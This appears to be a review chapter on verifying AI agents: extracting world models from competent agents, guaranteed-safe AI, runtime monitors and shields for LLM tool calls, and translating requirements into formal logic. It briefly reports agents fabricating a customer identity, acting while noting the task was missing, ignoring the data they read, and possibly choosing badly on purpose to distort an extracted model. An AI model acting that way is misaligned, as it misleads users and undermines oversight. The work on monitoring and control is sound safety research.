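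In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) note that when a probe is fitted to known states, it can be unclear whether the model of the world is in the agent, in the probe or in the two together. They also mention evidence, including work by Bush and colleagues (2025), that agents trained without an explicit model may learn to plan. Such studies usually establish that a feature matters by changing it and checking that the agent behaves as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues object that this risks circular reasoning, because an agent that adapts correctly to such changes must already have a causal model of the world.

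The objection matters less if we only ask whether a decoded quantity influences the action. Network A switches doors and network B does not, whatever we assume about their models of the world. But a few successful interventions do not prove that the belief drives the action in every situation.

Dennis and colleagues could prove statements about what an agent believes because their agents stored beliefs explicitly. A reliable probe would let a designer state similar requirements for a network, for example that it enters a room only if the decoded probability of finding the treasure there is at least 0.97. The proof would also need a bound on the probe's error that holds for every memory the agent can have.

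### Inferring a world model from competence

Richens and colleagues do not look inside the network. They prove that an agent which is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learnt how its world works, and that one can recover this knowledge from its choices. They make four assumptions:

- The world has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities stay the same, and every state is reachable from every other.
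- The agent observes the state and follows a deterministic policy that takes a goal as an input.
- A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as "eventually reach state s" or "be in state s′ at the next step", or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible one.

The policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most:

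> |P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses the agent's choices to measure its beliefs. Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens with probability 0.3 on each push and then falls shut. We give it the goal "push ten times, and open the door either at most k times or more than k times". The robot's first action must commit it to one of the two alternatives, and a competent robot picks the more probable one.

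| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | More than k |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | More than k |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | At most k |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | At most k |

The choice switches at k = 3, so we estimate the probability as 3/10. The robot has never output a probability, but it could not have chosen well without something equivalent to one. If δ is greater than zero, the switch may come slightly early or late, but this error matters less as the number of pushes grows.

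The same argument explains why the theorem fails for agents that optimise only for the next step. An agent that always picks the action most likely to succeed immediately makes the same choice whether the probabilities of success are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy gives no useful bounds on the transition probabilities.

The bound guarantees an error of at most 0.01 for the sticking door, with δ = 0.1, only if the agent is competent at goals with about 4,700 sub-goals. It is also weak for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, then with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 the error may be as large as 0.0047, almost five times the probability. An agent can therefore be highly competent without having learnt how often a rare accident happens.

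The method worked better than the theorem guarantees when Richens and colleagues tested it in a random world with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on increasing amounts of data, and all of the agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply to them. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learnt to handle longer goals.

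Richens and colleagues stress that the theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The recovered model describes the true behaviour of the world, not the agent's beliefs about it. If we instead assume that the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, the same algorithm returns that model, including its mistakes. This version is more interesting for verification, but it assumes that the agent has such a model.

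### When the agent cannot see the state

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent with incomplete observations would have to learn. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to such agents and to agents that act partly at random. The agent must now achieve more than half of the best possible success rate (δ < 1/2), since an agent that tossed a coin between two alternatives would reveal nothing about them. For goals with up to 2n + 1 sub-goals, the error is at most:

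> √( 2P(1 − P)L / n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

For the sticking door with δ = 0.1 and n = 1,000, this gives 0.020. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals, each with only two alternatives, are enough. For deterministic agents, the error then falls faster, in proportion to (log n)/n.

Surprisingly, the result holds even if every state looks the same, so that the agent observes nothing. This is because the goals have no deadline and every state is reachable from every other, so an agent that moves at random will eventually have tried the action in question n times. Its chances are then the same as if it could observe the state. Only the first action, which commits the agent to one of the alternatives, requires any knowledge of the world.

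Cifuentes points out that the goals refer to states the agent cannot observe, so the agent can achieve a goal without realising it. The third plan in the table at the beginning, which visits both dark rooms in turn, had this problem. If the goals refer to observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Cifuentes does not settle which transitions could still be recovered in that case, and adds that the theorem might no longer hold if slow success counted for less.

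An agent needs two things to update its beliefs: how actions change the world, and how probable each observation is in each state. The theorem recovers only the first, although the second matters more for the doors. We would therefore not find out whether the agent has learnt that the window is right 90% of the time. The theorem also does not recover what the agent believes at a given moment about where the treasure is. Finally, it assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out a monster that kills and most of the accidents that a safety specification is meant to prevent.

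### Guarantees relative to a world model

A proof needs a model, whether the model comes from an engineer or from a trained agent. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) base a research programme for advanced AI on this requirement. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system, since testers may miss serious failures and conditions change after deployment. A *guaranteed safe* system comes with a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that shows how well the system meets the specification according to the model.

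Their formal definition already allows for incomplete observations:

> policy: observation history → probabilities of actions
>
> world model: state and action → a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation
>
> specification: policy and world model → a number between 0 and 1

The verifier calculates or estimates this number. The model returns a *set* of distributions to represent ignorance as well as chance. For a look through the window, the set could contain every distribution in which the picture has a probability between 0.85 and 0.95 of being right.

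A learned world model would therefore have to predict what the agent's sensors report, including their errors. Its states would also have to include the causes of repeated errors, such as the warped glass. If the model predicted the world perfectly but treated the sensors as reliable, the plan "look once, then enter" would pass verification even though it fails in one run out of ten.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can interpret is at level 1, just above having no model. Causal models that human experts have fully checked are at level 3, and models proven to follow from the laws of physics are at level 4. They also consider a specification about beliefs, such as "never give advice that you believe to be harmful". Verifying it would require reliably extracting beliefs, which they say is difficult for black-box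 models.

One objection is that the world is too complex for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give several replies. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property that holds in the model for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound is correct, but it falls quickly as n grows, and with ε = 0.001 it is 0.37 after 1,000 steps. Someone also has to establish ε, which again takes real-world data.

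Their second reply is that an AI system can only be very dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and in that case the world must be predictable enough to model. The theorem of Richens and colleagues supports this. They suggest that one could extract the missing world model from the capable agent, and the model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable. But the theorem guarantees little about rare events, and its extension does not cover sensors. It also assumes that the agent does its best on the goals used to extract the model. If the agent chose badly on those goals, deliberately or not, the extracted model would be wrong, and so would any proof based on it.

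The third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Writing the assumptions down is useful because others can then challenge them, but they may still be false. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor to compare the model's predictions with what happens and to switch to a trusted backup system when the two diverge.

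They also mention extracting an interpretable policy from the network and proving guarantees about it, without a separate world model. They suspect that this will often be harder, because a good policy can be more complex than the world it acts in. For example, a program that plays chess well is longer than the rules of chess. The extracted controllers described earlier had at most 16 memory states, but their tasks were mazes and navigation problems, and their proofs still needed a POMDP.

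Work on the programme has continued. The British funding agency ARIA, to which Dalrymple belonged, paid for Cifuentes's extension of the theorem. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, argues against training an agent first and verifying it afterwards, because the verification result soon goes out of date if the agent or its surroundings keep changing. Delgrange proposes verifying the agent's world model while the agent learns it, and keeping a running estimate of how far the model can be trusted in each part of the world.

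One of Delgrange's examples is a warehouse delivery robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the model's training data include hardly anything from there and nothing about the forklifts that use it. A verifier that relied on the model would approve the route, whereas Delgrange's would have to mark it as uncertified until the robot had collected more data. The paper is a research agenda, and it notes that current estimates of a model's error are conservative and often assume that the data stay the same, but a robot that discovers a shortcut changes the data it collects.

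## Checking language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing text. A program gives the model a task, such as a message from a shop's customer, and a list of *tools*, which are functions such as "read order 17" or "refund order 17". The model writes a call, the program runs it and returns the output as text, and the model writes its next call. The log of messages, calls and outputs is the agent's observation history. Most of the shop's database and the customer's intentions are hidden from the agent, and nobody can simply read a belief set from the model. But the log records every call exactly, so a verifier can check rules about the calls without decoding beliefs.

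### Rules over tool calls

Suppose a shop wants no refund before the agent has read the order. In temporal logic, the rule for every order x is:

> ¬refund(x) W read(x)

The formula ¬refund(x) W read(x), where W means "weak until", is short for (¬refund(x) U read(x)) ∨ □¬refund(x). Either the agent reads order x and does not refund it before then, or it never refunds it. With the ordinary U, the agent would have to read every order in the database, even when a customer only asks for the opening hours. Without the x, reading order 18 would permit a refund of order 17.

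A monitor can enforce this rule by storing only one bit per order, to record whether the agent has read that order. If the agent has not read it, the monitor blocks the refund. This monitor is a shield, but much simpler than the shields for robots, which needed a belief set and a model of the world. The rule depends only on events in the log, so the monitor can always check whether a call would break it.

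*MENTOR* (2026) describes a shield for a wider range of rules. The rules cover the order of calls, restrictions that follow from a tool's output, and duties the agent must complete before it finishes. A solver also checks the calls' arguments, for example that a refund does not exceed the price paid. When the shield blocks a call, it shows the agent which call must come first or which arguments would be acceptable. While the model is writing, the shield can also mask the tokens (pieces of text) of unsafe calls and make those of useful calls more likely.

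*interwhen* (2026) uses a language model to propose the rules for checking an agent. It asks the model, for each tool, whether that tool needs information that another tool produces. For example, if a refund needs an order number and an amount, the agent must first call the tool that returns them. Morgenstern raised the same question about the parameters of an action in an account of knowledge preconditions. The rules that the language model proposes can be wrong or incomplete.

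### Whether the model used what it read

Suppose the shop refunds orders that are up to 30 days old. The table applies the rule to four logs.

| Calls | What the agent read | Rule satisfied? | Refund justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund(17) | Nothing | No | Unknown |
| read(18), refund(17) | Order 18 is 5 days old | No | Unknown |
| read(17), refund(17) | Order 17 is 5 days old | Yes | Yes |
| read(17), refund(17) | Order 17 is 90 days old | Yes | No |

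In the last row, the agent fetched the information and ignored it without breaking the rule. The third row does not show that the agent used the information either, because an agent that reads the order and then refunds whatever the customer asks for would produce both rows.

One remedy is to put the condition into the rule, so that the monitor blocks a refund unless the latest reading of the order showed an age of at most 30 days. Whenever a refund goes through, the agent and the monitor together then know, in Moses's sense, that the order qualifies, provided the database is right. This holds even if the model did not use the reading. The remedy works well if the tool returns the age as a number. For tasks and outputs in ordinary language, *MENTOR* relies on a second language model to label the text, and a proof about the rules does not cover that model's mistakes.

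The other remedy is to test the model. A developer can replay the run with the age changed from 5 to 90 days and check whether the model still attempts the refund. This test compares two runs, but a formula in linear temporal logic is evaluated on one run at a time, so it cannot express "the agent used what it read".

Checking the log is still worthwhile, because the final answer reveals even less. *AgentLTL* (2026), which scores logs against temporal rules, includes an example of an agent that gives the same answer whether or not it makes the calls that retrieve the facts. A test of the answer alone would give both runs the same result.

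### What a survey of the field found

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, searched six databases in May 2026 and reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. They found no system that gives a formally grounded safety guarantee for whole tasks. Three of their main findings are:

- On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from ordinary language into a planning language were correct.
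- In a study of household agents, a runtime monitor reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%.
- In a study of customer-service agents, a verifier blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings.

Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of all three as "Very Low", the lowest level of GRADE, a scale developed in medicine for grading evidence. At this level, the true figure probably differs substantially from the reported one. They gave the same rating to seven of the nine claims they graded, including these three, and rated the other two "Moderate". One "Moderate" claim is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark. The other concerns only whether translated formulas are well formed. They started each claim at "High", although GRADE starts observational studies at "Low", and they suggest that stricter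 readers lower every rating by one level.

The review has gaps. One person did the main screening, and a later check by three of its authors found ten eligible studies that the original search had missed. Each of the three findings above rests on a single study, so the methods of those studies matter.

### Translating requirements into formal languages

Planning software usually receives its problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file describes the available actions, and another describes the initial state and the goal. In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can write the second file from an English description. The problems came from three toy domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles.

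It is hard to decide whether a translation is correct in such a test, because many different files can describe the same problem. Zuo and colleagues turn each file into a graph of objects and facts, add every fact that the stated goal implies, and check whether the result matches the graph of a reference file, ignoring object names. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were well formed and a planner could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% were correct. In most cases, then, the planner would have found a valid plan for the wrong problem. The figure of 34.2% is for a smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, after training on this task.

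Newer models do far better. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, used about 60 problems from the same benchmark:

| Study | Model | Problems | Correct at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | GPT-4o | 15,943 | 24.8% |
| Rosa and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | 60 | 18.3% |
| Rosa and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 59 | 93.2% |
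| Rosa and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 60 | 96.7% |

The two studies are not directly comparable, because the later one used a small sample. But GPT-4.1-mini did about as badly on that sample as GPT-4o had done on the full set, so easier problems cannot explain most of the improvement. The survey's first finding is therefore out of date for problems of this kind. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, report similar results for goals that video-game testers had written informally. Each of the six models translated more than 92% of the goals correctly. All three authors work for a company that develops planning software.

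Problems that involve time and quantities remain harder to assess. After up to two rounds of repair, 93% to 100% of the translations by the two newer models passed every automatic check, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference file. A translation can differ from the reference file and still be correct, so the true rate of correct translations lies between these figures. In one of the checks, a language model compared the translation with the original text. Rosa and colleagues examined 24 of its verdicts on GPT-4.1-mini's translations by hand and agreed with 13, about as many as would be expected by chance.

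Translations into temporal logic can also be well formed but have the wrong meaning. The system in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced well-formed formulas in 93.7% of cases, but only 27.8% had the intended meaning. It still beat the language models it was compared with, although these were old ones such as GPT-4o. According to *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), current models often find a correct formula within a few attempts if the requirement has a clear trigger, response and time span, but keep failing on a few other requirements. Repeated attempts help only if somebody can recognise the correct formula. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that success falls as formulas become larger and more deeply nested.

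The refund rule shows how small such an error can be. A developer could easily translate "No refund before the order is read" as ¬refund(x) U read(x), which is well formed and looks right but also requires the order to be read eventually. A developer who tries the formula on a few logs, including one in which the agent does nothing, will notice the mistake.

### Predicting unsafe behaviour

The figure of 65.37% comes from Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*. Their monitor tries to intervene before a rule is broken. One of their examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Leaving is harmless at first, and by the time the ten minutes are up it is too late to prevent the violation. The method has four steps:

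1. Describe each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen".
2. Record 30 runs of the agent for each task, and count how often each combination of facts follows each other one. This gives a Markov chain.
3. While the agent runs, use the chain to calculate the probability that it will stay safe from the current situation onwards.
4. If this probability falls below a threshold, stop the agent or prompt it to reconsider.

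Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Prompts the agent to reconsider below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stops the agent below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Stops the agent below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |

The 65.37% in the survey is the relative reduction from 40.63% to 14.07%. The agent completed 47.74% of its tasks. Dantas and colleagues give the completion rate as 80.4%, which is actually the share of its original completion rate that the agent kept.

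The result is not a guarantee either. Wang and colleagues calculate that certifying such a model to within 0.1 takes at least 185 recorded runs, and often many more. The Markov chain also assumes that the agent's next step depends only on the current yes-or-no facts, whereas a language model responds to its whole history. The monitor can record the same facts in two runs even though the agent has read a warning in only one of them.

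The results also depend heavily on the alarm threshold. In a second set of tests, with simulated cars that no language model controlled, the monitor warned of a violation up to 38.66 seconds ahead at one threshold, but it also raised an alarm in every safe run. At the threshold with no false alarms, the longest warning was 15.84 seconds.

### Blocking actions without completing tasks

The customer-service result comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which used τ-bench, a set of simulated airline and shop tasks in which an agent talks to a customer and changes records in a database. The agent must verify the customer's identity before making changes, get explicit consent for irreversible ones and not make up data. A task counts as a safe success if the final database is correct and an audit of the log finds no violation.

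In one version of the agent, a verifier checks each action before it takes effect. The verifier is the same language model as the agent, with the shop's or airline's rules in its prompt. If it rejects an action, the agent tries again. After three rejections in a row, the system lets the last attempt through, which happened in fewer than 1.5% of runs. The table compares this version with a plain agent without a verifier.

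| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Safely, no verifier | Completed, verifier | Safely, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The verifier seems to have done little to help, and it at least doubled the amount of text the models had to process. Dantas and colleagues attribute the low rate of safe success to blocking, which they say drives agents to look for other unsafe routes. The table does not support this, because the rate was just as low without a verifier. Both models are small and failed most of the tasks anyway.

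The 94% figure applies only to GPT-OSS-20B in the shop domain, and it is hard to reconcile with the results there. If the verifier had stopped nearly all unsafe actions, the agent should have completed far fewer tasks while breaking a rule. It did so in 20.9% of all tasks with the verifier and 21.2% without it.

Most of this model's violations in the shop involved made-up identifiers. In one run without a verifier, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to share personal details. The agent guessed an identity, looking up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The database happened to accept the lookup, and the agent completed the task.

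Sah and colleagues propose a check by ordinary program code instead of a language model: every identifier in a call must already have appeared in the results of earlier calls. If we also accept what the customer has typed, the rule is:

> □( call uses identifier i → i appeared earlier in a message or an output )

This would have stopped the lookup of John Doe, but it would not stop an agent that had retrieved two customers' records and used the wrong one, since both identifiers would be in the log.

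*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules while the model is writing a call, steering it towards a permitted one. Dantas and colleagues report that this raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks it completed from 66.1% to 70.6%. Enforcement therefore need not make an agent less useful, at least with a stronger model and an enforcer that finds an alternative to the forbidden call. The 100% figure measures compliance with the rules as written, which may contain errors from the translation that produced them.

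### Asking for help unless one action remains

The executor of an epistemically feasible program always knows its next action. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, the closest counterpart for a robot whose planner is a language model. The planner forms a prediction set of possible next actions. If the set contains exactly one action, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks a person.

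The traveller with the unknown gate shows how the two ideas correspond. At home, the traveller does not know the gate, but "go to the airport" is the only sensible action, so the set has one member and the traveller does not need to ask. At an airport without a departures screen, the set would be {go to gate A, go to gate B}, and the traveller would have to ask. Asking is a sensing action, and the answer leaves one possible gate. The traveller needs to ask only when the possible situations require different actions, however many situations there are.

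The set comes from conformal prediction, so it contains the right action with a chosen probability, say 95%, for a new task from the same source as the calibration tasks. The robot makes a mistake without asking only if the set consists of a single wrong action, which happens in at most 5% of cases.

The share of mistakes among the actions the robot takes without asking can be much higher. Suppose the set has a single member in only 20% of cases. If all the misses fall among these, a quarter of the robot's unaided actions are wrong, and the guarantee still holds. A designer has to measure this error rate separately to know how far to trust the robot when it does not ask.

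The guarantee also depends on several other conditions:

- "Right" means right according to whoever labelled the calibration data.
- The right action has to be among the candidates that the language model proposed.
- The person has to answer correctly, and the robot has to carry out the action successfully.
- For a task with many steps, the designer has to calibrate on whole runs, as with the perception of a moving robot.

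The guarantee for an epistemically feasible program holds in every case its model covers. A prediction set may leave out the correct option in up to a fixed share of cases, but it doesn't require a model of the world, and nobody has such a model for most of the tasks people give to language models.

Later work has applied the idea to the specification itself. ConformalNL2LTL, which *NeuroSTAR* (2026) cites, translates instructions into temporal logic with conformal guarantees of correctness. These guarantees limit how often translations are wrong on average, but they do not establish that any particular formula is correct.

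### Whether models notice what is missing

Most language-model agents have no calibrated threshold for asking the user a question. They may have a tool for doing so, but the model decides when to use it.

*QuestBench* (2025) tests this skill in its simplest form. A problem is underspecified if the given facts do not determine the value in question, so someone with only those facts does not know it. The model sees a problem with one fact missing and must pick the right question from a list. Models at the time struggled even with this task.

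Tests from 2026 use longer tasks, in which the agent has to notice for itself that information is missing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models 100 sessions each of office tasks with important details missing. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked, their first question came on average about halfway through the task, when an agent may already have done a lot of work based on a wrong assumption.

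A low rate of questions is not necessarily a fault, because some missing details do no harm. The tasks came from *LHAW* (2026), which distinguishes missing details that make the task fail, those that lead to a valid but unintended result, and those the agent can do without. *LHAW* also reports that on programming tasks, being able to ask questions raised GPT-5.2's success rate by 22 percentage points to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing, but it had the highest success rate without asking, at 79%.

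*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) tests a case where the model clearly needs to ask a question. It replaces the whole task description with unreadable text and lets the model either act or ask what the task is. GPT-5.6 Sol still acted in 81.3% of its responses in a simulated household, 36.7% in a simulated science laboratory and 94.6% in an online shop. Exploring cannot reveal what the user wanted, though looking around before asking might be reasonable. In some responses, the models stated that the task was missing and then acted anyway.

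These results may depend on both the model and the software around it. *AM-Bench* (2026) therefore adapts 48 tasks so that researchers can vary the missing information, the model and the software separately.

A designer can avoid relying on the model's judgement where the stakes are high. The rule ¬delete(x) W confirm(x) requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before it deletes anything, whether or not it has noticed an ambiguity. The drawback is that the agent must ask every time, even when the instruction was clear. A rule that required a question only for ambiguous instructions would need a reliable way to recognise them, and the log contains the user's words but not their intended meaning.
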